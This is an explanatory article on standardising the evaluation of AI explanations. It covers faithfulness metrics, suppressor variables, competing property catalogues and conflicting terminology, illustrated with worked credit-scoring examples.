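# Can formal frameworks standardise the evaluation of AI explanations?

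## What AI explanations are and what a standard for judging them would fix

An AI explanation is information that someone receives about why an AI model behaved as it did. For example, when a bank's scoring system estimates the probability that a loan applicant will default, the explanation might be a list of the facts that most affected the estimate, or a paragraph of reasons. An explanation method is the procedure that produces the explanation. The field that develops these methods, explainable AI (XAI), exists because many current models, from large collections of decision trees to language models, have too many internal parameters for anyone to read their reasoning directly.

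An AI explanation can be wrong, or it can be right but unhelpful to the person who receives it. Formal frameworks try to provide a way to tell these cases apart. They define the qualities a good explanation should have and attach formulas to those qualities, so that two people who score the same explanation get the same number. Ideally, one framework would work across tasks and kinds of model, but this is hard because so many different things count as explanations.

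### One loan application, several kinds of explanation

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit-scoring model from a public set of 32,581 consumer loan applications. It combines the outputs of four tree-based learners and a neural network, and nobody can tell by inspection how it reaches a prediction. In one worked case, a 34-year-old applicant who earns $92,000 and rents a home asks for $92,000 to fund a venture. The model put the probability of default at 94%, far above its cut-off of about 36%.

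A *feature attribution* gives each input a number for its importance to this one output. Here the loan amount scored +0.33, roughly three times the next largest value, and income scored −0.06, meaning it slightly lowered this applicant's estimated risk. Pratama and Tseng got these numbers by averaging the results of two popular methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides a model's output among the inputs by a rule from game theory. LIME makes small changes to the input and fits a simple linear formula to the model's responses. A *rationale* picks out part of the input as the basis of the output and need not include weights. For this applicant, it might consist of the loan amount and the fact that they rent. If the model also read a covering letter, the rationale might be a few phrases from it.

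A *counterfactual explanation* is a changed input for which the model would have given a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with £45,000. For the 34-year-old, a counterfactual could be the same application for a sum small enough to bring the score under the cut-off. A decision usually has several counterfactuals, and Wachter and colleagues point out that the one with the smallest change is not always the most helpful.

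Other people involved in the same loan may want a different kind of explanation. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) presents a software toolkit designed at IBM and illustrates it with a lending example. A loan officer checking a recommendation can look at *similar examples*, which are past applicants whose files resemble the current one. A bank executive cares more about whether the model is reasonable overall than about any single applicant, and can use a *surrogate model*, which approximates the complicated model with something simpler, such as a short list of rules.

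*Written reasons* are what most people would recognise as an explanation. Pratama and Tseng passed the strongest attributions to a small language model, Phi-2, and asked it for a few sentences of prose. It wrote that the applicant's risk was high because of age, income and home ownership, and that the venture purpose raised it further. The attributions for age, income and venture purpose all pointed towards lower risk, and the text left out the loan amount. Pratama and Tseng note that this single audited case gives no failure rate, but it shows that fluent reasons can contradict the attributions they are meant to describe. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026), which studies the same idea in credit risk, concludes that language models can narrate rankings computed by an established method but should not replace that method.

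Finally, there are *internal features*, which matter most when the model is a language model. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a sparse autoencoder re-expresses a language model's internal activity in terms of components, only a few of which are active at a time. The hope is that each active component matches a recognisable concept. A second AI model then looks at the texts that activate a component most strongly and gives it a label, such as "references to London". *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) uses these labelled features in finance to identify credit risk and bias.

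A single lending decision could come with a column of signed numbers, a hypothetical application, a past customer's file or a paragraph of English. It is not obvious what it would mean for one of these to be better than another.

### Properties, metrics and the three levels of evaluation

Explanations can be compared on qualities such as faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour, and compactness, which is its size or simplicity. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) calls these conceptual qualities "properties" and separates them from metrics, which turn them into measurable quantities. For example, a metric for compactness can simply count the features in the explanation.

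Faithfulness takes more work to measure. The metric in Arya and colleagues' toolkit replaces one feature at a time with a neutral "base" value, records the probability that the model then gives to its original answer, and correlates those probabilities with the importance scores in the explanation. The formula is φ = −ρ(θ, **p**), where θ is the list of importance scores, **p** is the list of probabilities and ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Because of the minus sign, φ is high when replacing the features with high importance scores tends to lower that probability most. The formula leaves the choice of base value to the user. Zero is a natural choice for a pixel in a greyscale image, but there is no equally natural "no information" value for a person's income.

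Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) introduced the usual vocabulary for testing explanations in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They criticised researchers for largely relying on a sense of "you'll know it when you see it", and sorted evaluations by how close each one comes to testing real people doing real work.

*Functionally grounded* evaluation has no human participants and uses a formal definition as a stand-in for quality. The correlation above is one example, and a count of features is another.

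*Human-grounded* evaluation has people do simplified tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest asking participants which of two explanations is better, what would have to change for the model to give another answer, or what the model will output given an explanation and an input. Researchers now call how well people make that last prediction simulatability. Laypeople can take part, which keeps the cost down.

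*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with the intended users on the actual task. For the credit model, loan officers would review real files, and the measure might be how many of the model's mistakes they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how well the same users do with explanations written by other people.

In their 2017 paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim said that functionally grounded evaluation, which relies on computed metrics, is most appropriate once human experiments have validated the proxy, for example by showing that people understand sparser models better. This condition is easy to miss because people often present the scheme as a list of options ordered by cost. Doshi-Velez and Kim allowed exceptions for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical. Outside those exceptions, a functionally grounded score depends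 on earlier work with people, and where nobody has done that work, it is unclear what a high score is evidence of.

### Terms, formulas and pass marks

"Standardise" can mean at least three things here, and arguments about whether it is possible tend to slide between them.

The weakest kind of standard is a set of *shared terms*, where everyone uses the same words for the same properties. The field does not have this yet. Gipiškis and Kurasova reviewed eleven surveys of evaluation metrics and found metrics that shared a name but had different definitions, and properties that went by several names. What one group calls faithfulness, another may call fidelity or correctness. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers shift between technical and everyday senses of even the word "explanation" without noticing. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky,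 Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), which sorts the metrics of 362 publications into 41 groups, reserves "explanation" for the procedure and uses the Latin *explanans* for its output.

*Shared formulas* go further by having everyone who reports faithfulness compute it in the same way. Scores would then be comparable between studies, which they mostly are not at present because several metrics can target one property and lead to different conclusions. But even exact formulas that everyone agreed on would not settle which property matters. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) illustrates this with a benchmark built on seven sets of rules, some for access to computer systems and some for eligibility for US benefits. In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets over the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home, and either fact alone bars admission. A language model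 asked to explain the refusal cited the assets. That explanation is true and gets full marks on two measures of correctness. It gets zero on a measure of whether changing the cited facts could reverse the decision, because a family that reduced its assets would still be refused over the home. The benchmark concentrates on refusals with several grounds, and among 17,859 explanations with a perfect score on one of the correctness measures, 37% would leave the person refused even if the cited facts changed.

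*Shared pass marks*, under which the same scores count as good enough everywhere, are the strongest kind of standard. At present, researchers tend to set their own. Pratama and Tseng's protocol set three limits for their credit system, all on the model's predictions. Calibration error had to stay below 0.05 but was 0.117. The average shift in the prediction under a 1% disturbance of the inputs also had to stay below 0.05 but was 0.078. The gap between groups of applicants had to stay below 0.10, and did. The one diagnostic about explanations measured how much the attributions varied among similar applicants. They varied a great deal, and Pratama and Tseng counted this as a failure, but their table has no threshold for how much variation is acceptable.

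These kinds of standard have different requirements, so whether formal frameworks can standardise evaluation may well depend on which kind is meant. Agreement on terms is mostly a matter of convention, and a field can reach it while disagreeing about everything else. A shared formula requires evidence that the number tracks the property. A pass mark requires that evidence and also a view about how much error is tolerable and for whom. A developer hunting for bugs might accept a score that would be indefensible for an explanation sent to a refused applicant. Some proposals do not establish even shared terms. Gipiškis and Kurasova's evaluation card is a template on which the inventors of a metric state what property it targets, what it assumes and how someone could game it. The card prescribes no metric and sets no pass mark, and its designers acknowledge that it does not resolve whether one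 paper's "faithfulness" means the same as another's "fidelity".

### Why people want a standard

The case for more agreement rests partly on how researchers work now. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argue that the field works backwards by developing methods before asking what they are for. They examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences, which they date to 2023 and 2024, although their table of results also has a column for a 2025 conference. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method and roughly 17%, or about a hundred papers, proposed a new evaluation metric, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve. Some 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% claimed to include a user study.

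These percentages deserve some caution because a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, helped select the papers and answered twenty yes-or-no questions about what each one claimed. Researchers checked 25 pairs of paper and question, and its answers matched theirs on 22 of them (88%), so the true rate of agreement could plausibly lie between about 70% and 96%. An error rate of around 12% matters much more for a figure of 11% than for one of 77%, because a modest number of mistaken "yes" answers could make up a good part of the 11%. The sample is also broader than the word "explanation" suggests, since about half the papers claimed to study models that are interpretable by design. In such models the explanation is the model itself, so a separate test of faithfulness is less pressing, and the 56% may understate how often researchers run one where it is needed.

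User studies do seem rare, although the exact share depends heavily on how one counts. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a much larger literature and found human studies in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. This is best read as a minimum, because they looked only at papers whose titles or abstracts contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" and so missed studies mentioned only in the body of a paper. Moshkovitz and colleagues left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. When they applied the same questions to 2025 papers from a computer vision conference and a language processing conference, they found user studies in about 19% of the papers at each.

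Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Of 34 respondents, 15 (44.1%) said they had not known how to check the quality of the explanations. Twelve had used a clear quantitative metric and four had run a user study. Eight had either not checked correctness at all or had assumed it because the explanations fitted their expectations. The sample is small, and "practitioners" is a loose term for it, since 70.6% worked in academia and about 18% in industry. The researchers excluded nine other respondents who used only models that are interpretable by design. That seems fair given the questions, and including them would lower the 44.1% only to 41.9%. People who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, in which case the true picture could be worse, but 34 volunteers are weak evidence about the profession either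 way. Still, the survey shows that a fair number of people with direct experience of these methods, most of them researchers, did not know how to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

Moshkovitz and colleagues list "gold standard" datasets and benchmarks among the field's open problems, but for evaluation with people they "do not advocate a single universal benchmark", because the details vary too much from one domain to another. They instead ask evaluators to state, for every evaluation, the task, the people the explanation is for and what would count as success.

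## Stating the purpose and choosing the properties

Moshkovitz and colleagues want evaluators to say who an explanation is for and what it should achieve. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, include both in their definition of an explanation, which is a representation of a model in some language, for an audience and a purpose. They call a model explainable if it has an explanation that is accurate to the model, uses a language the audience can understand and achieves its purpose.

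In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, a refused applicant who wants to reapply might need two sentences of English, while a developer looking for inputs to delete could work from a table of signed numbers. M is the same for both, but A, L and P differ, and so does the evidence needed to show that the explanation is good. Anyone with access to the model can check accuracy. Checking whether applicants understand the two sentences requires testing them with applicants, and whether the sentences achieve their purpose depends on what happens at the next application.

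The definition lists what evaluators must specify but includes no rule for choosing it. Two teams could both follow the definition and test quite different things, although their readers could at least see the difference.

Merry and colleagues also want an explanation to contain a claim that someone can check. They split an explanation into a hypothesis about what some part of the model does and evidence that the hypothesis is true. One of their hypotheses is that part of a health model produces a U-shaped risk curve with its lowest point at age 50. If that part computes β₁(age − 50)² + β₀, with β₁ positive, then the slope is zero at 50 and the curve bends upwards on both sides, which proves the claim. A patient can read the hypothesis and leave the proof to a statistician. Most researchers in the field would call a list of importance scores an explanation, but by this standard it is not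 yet one, because it contains no claim about what the model does with each feature.

### When a model needs a feature that is unrelated to the outcome

Merry and colleagues note that someone can explain a model fully and correctly even if the model is wrong about the world. Less obviously, a reader can form a false belief even when the model is right and the explanation is right about the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand, which follows here with one sign changed.

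The outcome to predict is y = z. The model sees two features, x₁ = z + n and x₂ = n, where the noise n is independent of z. So x₁ is a noisy reading of the outcome and x₂ is a reading of the noise alone. The best linear model is

x₁ − x₂ = (z + n) − n = z,

which is right every time. It needs x₂ to cancel the noise, but x₂ on its own carries no information about y. A feature like this is known as a suppressor variable.

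An explanation that credits x₂ describes the model correctly, since the model gives x₂ a weight of −1. But it misleads readers about the data, because they would naturally conclude that x₂ goes up or down with the outcome. Haufe and colleagues also describe a more realistic case, a disease whose prevalence depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading, so age appears among the important features.

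The weight on a suppressor can be large. In another of their examples, the two features have correlated noise, with correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and only x₁ carries information about the outcome. The best linear classifier gives x₂ a weight of −c·s₁/s₂ relative to the weight on x₁. If c is 0.8 and s₁ is twice s₂, the weight on the uninformative feature is 1.6 times as large in magnitude as the weight on the informative one.

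The first example also shows how advice can go wrong. Suppose z = 2 and n = 1, so that x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 and the output is 2. A counterfactual explanation might propose lowering x₂ to 0 while keeping x₁ at 3, which raises the output to 3. But x₁ contains the same noise, so if n falls to 0, x₁ falls to 2, and neither the output nor the outcome y changes.

Haufe and colleagues rule out such cases with a formal condition, the *statistical association property*. A feature attribution method has the property if it gives a feature non-zero importance only when that feature is statistically associated with y. SHAP, LIME and several other popular methods lack it, as do counterfactual explanations. Common tests of faithfulness do not detect the problem, because removing x₂ makes the predictions worse, so it seems correct to give x₂ importance.

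A method called Pattern does better here. It relates the model's output to one feature at a time, and since the output equals z and x₂ is independent of z, x₂ scores zero. But a developer who deleted x₂ because of that score would ruin the model. Comparing Pattern with SHAP makes little sense until someone specifies whether they want to know which features the model uses or which are associated with the outcome.

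Haufe and colleagues go further and treat the statistical association property as necessary for every purpose they discuss: checking models and data, making scientific discoveries and finding things to intervene on. This seems too strong. Suppose a disease occurs when a person carries exactly one of two gene variants, and half the population carries each variant, independently of the other. Half of the people with the first variant have the disease, and so do half of those without it, so that variant alone has no association with the disease. The same is true of the second, yet the two together completely determine who has the disease. A method with the property would have to give both variants zero importance, so a geneticist using it would miss the kind of interaction that Haufe and colleagues list among the hoped-for discoveries. Still, the objection is possible only because they stated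 the property precisely, which supports their wider argument.

### From a broad goal to a formal question

Haufe and colleagues, like Moshkovitz and colleagues, argue more broadly that researchers should define a problem before they design or compare methods for solving it, and complain that the usual order is the reverse. The 2016 paper that introduced LIME, for instance, did not define which features LIME ought to highlight, so its output cannot be checked against an independent answer. Haufe and colleagues would start with interviews, questionnaires and panels to find out what people need to know, turn those needs into formal requirements and only then design methods. Theoretical analysis would follow, then tests on data whose correct explanations are known by construction, and finally improvements to secondary qualities such as robustness.

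They expect this process to produce several distinct problems. A regulator may want to know whether sex unduly affects a hiring model, a physician may want to know whether a clinical model relies on features with no biological relevance, and a developer may want to know which inputs a model uses at all. A non-zero weight on sex shows the developer that the model uses that input, but it does not show the regulator whether the influence is undue, because the model might be exploiting information about sex or subtracting it out, as the linear model does with x₂.

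Formalising a question can also reveal that nobody can answer it with the data at hand. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and colleagues on recourse, the changes a person could make to get a different output. Karimi and colleagues define it as the smallest set of interventions, in a causal model of the data, that produces the desired output. Finding this set generally requires complete knowledge of the causal model, a requirement that informal promises of "actionable explanations" leave unstated. People rarely have that knowledge and cannot recover it from observations alone.

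Formalisation cannot show that the formal question is the one people meant to ask. Haufe and colleagues accept this and rely instead on consensus within interdisciplinary teams.

*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) proposes a procedure for turning goals into research tasks. It starts with the goals people state for explainable AI, such as trust, accountability and safety, and classifies each by what it constrains, what role it plays and what kind of reason supports it. Fairness, for example, constrains the AI system, so an explanation may reveal unfairness but cannot correct it. Experts then draw a graph in which an arrow from one goal to another means that the first must be in place before it makes sense to pursue the second. For each goal, they check whether there is a clear definition, a formal expression, an algorithm that can achieve it and a way to measure it, and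 anything missing becomes a research task.

One worked example concerns people who oversee an AI system to prevent harm. Faithfulness and robustness have usable tests. *Chronology*, which requires explanations to preserve the order of causes and effects, has formulas, but few explanation methods implement them. Understandability, effectiveness and fit with the context, which depend more on the overseer, lack precise definitions.

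The resulting tasks are still broad. One is to design interfaces that make explanations understandable and actionable in real settings, which is closer to a research programme than a benchmark. The classification and the graph also depend on expert judgement, so another team could produce a different list, and no one has tested the procedure on a large scale. Its most useful part may be the requirement to separate goals for the explanation from goals for the system or the institution around it.

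### What an applicant needs and what a scientist needs

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, compare a loan applicant with a scientist who hopes to learn something from a model that predicts protein interactions. The applicant needs a list of features with no false positives, so that changing what is on the list changes the output. They may also have little time or patience, so the list should be short. The scientist can tolerate some false positives, because domain knowledge helps to weed them out, but a false negative could hide a discovery. The scientist may also be willing to spend much longer on the explanation.

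The applicant and the scientist both want faithfulness, but they care about opposite errors, so a single score that weighs both errors equally would suit neither. A length limit that protected the applicant might deprive the scientist of the one feature worth investigating.

Suppressors complicate the comparison, because "false positive" can mean two things. In the example above, x₂ is a true positive if the explanation is meant to describe the model, but a false positive if it is meant to describe the data. An applicant who only wants a different output mostly needs to know about the model and which changes are possible in practice. A scientist looking for hypotheses needs to know about the data, and domain knowledge may not help much in spotting false positives, since the model is being used because nobody yet knows which features matter. Haufe and colleagues point out that a method may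 highlight the same suppressor consistently, which would make the mistake look like a solid finding.

Other purposes call for other properties. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports on a seminar whose participants selected properties for several purposes. For auditing, they chose fidelity, stability, coverage of as many cases as possible, the auditor's actual understanding and the auditor's self-reported trust, and they set aside how well the person and the AI perform together. For improving a model, that joint performance was one of the main measures, and the satisfaction of end users mattered less. These selections are the considered opinions of specialists and are not based on experiments. It is also not obvious why an auditor's trust in the system should count in an explanation's favour, since a good explanation of a bad system ought to reduce that trust.

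### Three catalogues of properties

Choosing properties is harder because there is no agreed list. In a talk that Stumpf and colleagues summarise, Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth reported finding nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications. The count was preliminary, and Speith noted that many of the terms overlap or are synonyms, so the number of distinct properties is probably much lower.

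Subhash and colleagues surveyed the mathematical definitions in the literature and found that almost all of them fell into four families. Nauta and colleagues surveyed about 300 papers to produce the Co-12 catalogue of twelve properties, whose names all begin with "co". VXAI, the framework of Dembinsky and colleagues, has seven properties, and each of its 41 groups of metrics can serve more than one property. The table lines up the three catalogues by what each property is about, though the matches are approximate.

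| What the property is about | Four families (Subhash and colleagues) | Co-12 (Nauta and colleagues) | VXAI (Dembinsky and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about the model | Faithfulness | Correctness, completeness | Fidelity |
| Little change when the input changes slightly | Robustness | Continuity | Continuity |
| Same explanation when someone repeats the procedure | No separate family | Consistency | Consistency |
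| Small size and simple parts | Compactness | Compactness, covariate complexity | Parsimony |
| Match with what people expect | Rejected | Coherence, contrastivity | Plausibility |
| Equal quality for different groups | Homogeneity | None | None |
| An explanation available for every case | None | None | Coverage |
| Speed and range of models | None | None | Efficiency |
| Relevance to the user, format, stated certainty, interaction | Left to user studies or other fields | Context, composition, confidence, controllability | Mostly excluded |

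Subhash and colleagues say that their mathematical approach unifies the twelve properties of Co-12 into four, but the last row suggests that it leaves some out. Controllability, for example, which is the extent to which a user can interact with an explanation, has no formula in any of the four families. Subhash and colleagues do discuss "human-centric" qualities, such as whether an explanation encourages people to rely on the model appropriately, but they hold that only user studies can truly measure them.

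Dembinsky and colleagues exclude controllability because it belongs to the presentation and because the only available measure involves users. They drop composition because it is a matter of format. They also drop context, which depends on the needs of particular users and so can't be captured by a computed proxy, although they think plausibility covers some of it. They leave out confidence because they regard a confidence score as extra information that would itself need evaluating. These exclusions make sense for a catalogue of metrics that work without human participants, but they mean that a property can be dropped for being hard to compute, however much it matters to the reader. Most of what they exclude is what Merry and colleagues put under audience and purpose.

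Fairness is a harder case. Dembinsky and colleagues leave it out because it concerns the model's behaviour, and an explanation is only a means of inspecting that. But *homogeneity*, the fourth family in Subhash and colleagues' scheme, is about the explanations themselves. One version of it measures how closely the explanations match the model for each group of people and reports the largest shortfall:

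gap = max over groups g of (F − F_g),

where F is the average faithfulness over everyone and F_g is the faithfulness for group g. A credit model could treat two groups identically while its explanations matched it 95% of the time for one group and 70% of the time for the other. The reason for excluding the fairness of a model does not apply to this gap, and an evaluator who works from VXAI alone would have no heading under which to look for it.

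Subhash and colleagues are also somewhat inconsistent about which properties they cover. They criticise Co-12 for omitting fairness, safety and privacy and say they include these, but their closing discussion sets privacy aside on the grounds that privacy research already has its own measures.

The sharpest disagreement is over plausibility. Dembinsky and colleagues include it because people find explanations easier to accept and interpret when they match expectations. Subhash and colleagues argue that it is not a property of explanations at all. If an explanation looks implausible, either the explanation method has failed, which is a problem of faithfulness, or the model really is behaving oddly and the explanation has correctly exposed this. The blood-pressure model doesn't quite fit either case. A doctor who knows that the disease is unrelated to age would find it implausible for age to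 be important, even though nothing is wrong with the model or the explanation. If anything, this strengthens the case against scoring plausibility, because a faithful explanation of a good model would get a lower score. Dembinsky and colleagues reduce this problem by ranking fidelity above plausibility, but they also let users reweight the properties for each application.

### One word for several quantities

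Even a property that appears in every catalogue can have a name that means something else elsewhere. "Sensitivity" is a good example. Write E(x) for the list of importance scores at input x. *Max-sensitivity* is the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by at most r:

max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

Low values are good. *Sensitivity-n*, in contrast, is a condition that an explanation should meet. For every set S of n features, the scores must add up to the change in output when those features go back to a baseline value:

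Σ E(x)ᵢ over i in S = f(x) − f(x with S at baseline).

Max-sensitivity and sensitivity-n can favour different explanations of the same model. Suppose the model is f = x₁ − x₂, the input is (3, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). One explanation lists the weights, (1, −1), which are the same for every input, so its max-sensitivity is zero, the best possible value. But resetting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3, and the explanation gives x₁ a score of only 1, so it fails sensitivity-n for n = 1. Another explanation lists the contributions, (3, −1). It satisfies sensitivity-n for both n = 1 and n = 2, but its scores change with the inputs, and its max-sensitivity is r. If a paper reported only that one explanation did better on "sensitivity", readers could not tell which property the result referred to.

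Haufe and colleagues describe a third usage, a *sensitivity* axiom with two parts. If an input differs from the baseline in one feature and gets a different prediction, that feature must have non-zero importance. If the function does not depend on a feature, that feature must have zero importance. Both explanations of x₁ − x₂ satisfy the axiom.

"Robustness" usually means that explanations barely change when inputs do. *Subset-robustness*, however, is the size of the smallest change to only an explanation's highest-ranked features that would alter the model's classification. A low value is better because it indicates that those features matter. Subhash and colleagues therefore group it under faithfulness.

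"Completeness" is no better. In work on explanations made of high-level concepts, it has meant the share of a model's accuracy, above chance, that someone could recover from the concepts alone. If the model is right 90% of the time, the best predictor based on the concepts is right 80% of the time and guessing gives 50%, then completeness is (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75. For feature attributions, some researchers use the same word for an equation that either holds or fails:

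Σ E(x)ᵢ = f(x) − f(x₀),

where the sum runs over all features and x₀ is the baseline. This equation has collected several names of its own. It also goes by "summation-to-delta", and it is the special case of sensitivity-n in which n is the total number of features. "Relevance conservation", from a method that passes importance backwards through a neural network, takes the same form if the output at the baseline is zero. For the contributions above, all of these names describe the fact that 3 − 1 = 2.

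The most consequential clash of definitions concerns faithfulness. The word usually means how correctly an explanation describes the model, and even people who agree on that meaning have many competing formulas for it. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) instead uses it to mean how well an explanation reflects the true relationships between features and outcomes in the data. Li simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula, trained several accurate models on them and computed SHAP values for each model. Under the true formula, credit utilisation matters slightly more than delinquencies, with values of 25 and 24. For one of the neural networks, the order was reversed, with values of 22.6 and 25.4. If those values describe the network correctly, they are faithful in the usual sense but not fully faithful in Li's.

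Li's quantity is a reasonable one to want, because it is close to what a scientist looking for hypotheses needs and to what Haufe and colleagues say existing methods fail to deliver. Li cites Nauta and colleagues in support of the definition, but in Dembinsky and colleagues' account of Co-12, correctness is about what drives the model. A reader who follows the citation could therefore mistake Li's quantity for Co-12 correctness and compare scores that have little to do with each other.

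### How far the terms are shared

All three catalogues include accuracy about the model, steadiness under small changes and small size, and their names for these are easy to translate. This shared core of three properties is much more manageable than 250. But the names are not converging. Participants in the seminar that Stumpf and colleagues report preferred "fidelity" because "faithfulness" suggests belief or trust. Dembinsky and colleagues chose "continuity" to avoid confusion with the robustness of the model. Both reasons are sensible, but each choice gives readers another name to translate. Li's paper shows that, four years after Subhash and colleagues set out to harmonise the vocabulary, a researcher could still give its central term a different meaning, though a single case cannot show how common such misunderstandings are.

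Outside the core, the disagreements are more about substance than wording. Dembinsky and colleagues count plausibility as a property and Subhash and colleagues do not. Both positions could be recorded in a glossary, but that would not settle which is right. The same goes for whether a particular user's needs belong in the evaluation of an explanation or in a later test of the whole system.

A simple convention of stating what each core property is a property of, and which formula measures it, would remove much of the confusion. Speith similarly suggests that evaluations should distinguish between understanding an explanation, an output and a model. The suppressor example adds the data to that list. One vocabulary could then include both "faithful to the model" and "faithful to the data", and a reader would know that only an explanation meant to be faithful to the model should credit x₂.

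## Turning faithfulness into a formula

Faithfulness to the model appears in every catalogue of properties, so it is a natural place to look for a shared formula. Most of the many candidates involve changing the input and checking whether the model's output responds as the explanation would lead someone to expect. They differ in how the input is changed and which responses count as good, and these differences can decide which of two explanations gets the better score.

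### Three metrics and one small model

A made-up credit model is simple enough to check by hand. It estimates the probability that an applicant will default from four yes-or-no facts: a missed payment (A), a court judgment for debt (B), a short credit history (C) and a recent change of address (D). The estimate is

s = 0.24 + 0.6 (if A or B is present) + 0.05 (if C is present) + 0.01 (if D is present).

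The model adds the 0.6 only once, even if A and B are both present. An applicant with all four therefore gets 0.90, and the lender refuses the loan.

Two popular metrics score rationales. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined them for a benchmark of models that classify text. *Sufficiency* is how far the score falls when the model sees only the rationale R:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone).

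Lower values are better, because a small fall means that the rationale nearly produces the output by itself. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the score falls when the model sees everything except the rationale:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R).

Higher values are better here, because a large fall suggests that the output depended on what the rationale included. Two possible rationales for the refused applicant score as follows.

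| Rationale | Score from rationale alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| {A, C} | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The two metrics rank the rationales in opposite orders. Once A is in the rationale, adding B doesn't change the score, while adding C raises it by 0.05, so {A, C} does better on sufficiency. But the 0.6 disappears only if A and B are both removed, so {A, B} does much better on comprehensiveness.

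*Infidelity* applies to feature attributions. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat the list of importance scores φ as a prediction of how the output will change when the input does:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²].

I is a change to the input, φ·I is the score drop the attribution predicts, and s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual drop. E averages over the changes the evaluator chooses. Lower values are better.

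Suppose the evaluator removes one feature at a time. Removing A alone changes nothing, because B still triggers the 0.6, and the same is true of removing B. The four removals therefore lower the output by 0, 0, 0.05 and 0.01. The attribution (0, 0, 0.05, 0.01) predicts all four falls, so its infidelity is 0. The attribution (0.3, 0.3, 0.05, 0.01) is wrong by 0.3 for both A and B, so its infidelity is (0.09 + 0.09 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.045. Yet only this second attribution gives any weight to the missed payment and the court judgment, which together account for 0.60 of the 0.66 that the applicant's record adds. The correlation metric in Arya and colleagues' toolkit also removes one feature at a time, and it gives the first attribution a perfect 1 and the second −0.65.

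In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in work on language models, and traced the existing tests to a few unstated assumptions. One is that parts of the input contribute independently, which lets researchers test an explanation by erasing the parts it marks as important. This assumption fails in the credit model because what A contributes depends entirely on whether B is present.

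The definition of infidelity doesn't require removing one feature at a time, though. If the evaluator removes each of the 15 possible sets of features equally often, the two attributions score 0.096 and 0.048, and the one that includes A and B scores better. If the evaluator only removes all four features together, infidelity depends only on the attribution's total. Any attribution that adds up to 0.66 then gets a perfect score, including (0, 0, 0, 0.66), which attributes the refusal entirely to the change of address.

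Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the evaluator makes tiny changes to single features, the best possible attribution is the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each feature. If the evaluator sets single features to zero, the best attribution lists how far the output falls when each feature is removed alone, which is the first attribution above. For a particular weighting over sets of features, the best attribution is the Shapley value, which SHAP estimates and which is the second attribution above. This result unifies the explanation methods, as Yeh and colleagues say, but it also means that an evaluator who chooses the changes largely chooses which method scores best.

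### The same names with different formulas

Researchers have also altered sufficiency and comprehensiveness without renaming them. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, which is harmless as long as readers notice. Subhash and colleagues take the absolute value of both metrics, which discards the sign. If removing the rationale raises the model's confidence by 0.2, the original comprehensiveness is −0.2, which DeYoung and colleagues regard as an indication that something is wrong. With absolute values, it is +0.2 and counts in the rationale's favour.

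*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) checks whether the predicted class changes instead of measuring how far the score falls. If the credit model predicts default when the score is above 0.5, both rationales preserve that prediction on their own, so they tie on sufficiency. Only removing {A, B} reverses the prediction, so {A, B} scores higher on comprehensiveness. This change of measure alone removes the conflict in the table.

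A rationale that lists all four facts has a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.66, the best possible values here, but it doesn't show the applicant which facts mattered. DeYoung and colleagues therefore limit the length when they turn importance scores into rationales. One version sets the limit at the average length of the passages that human annotators marked in each dataset, and another averages the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

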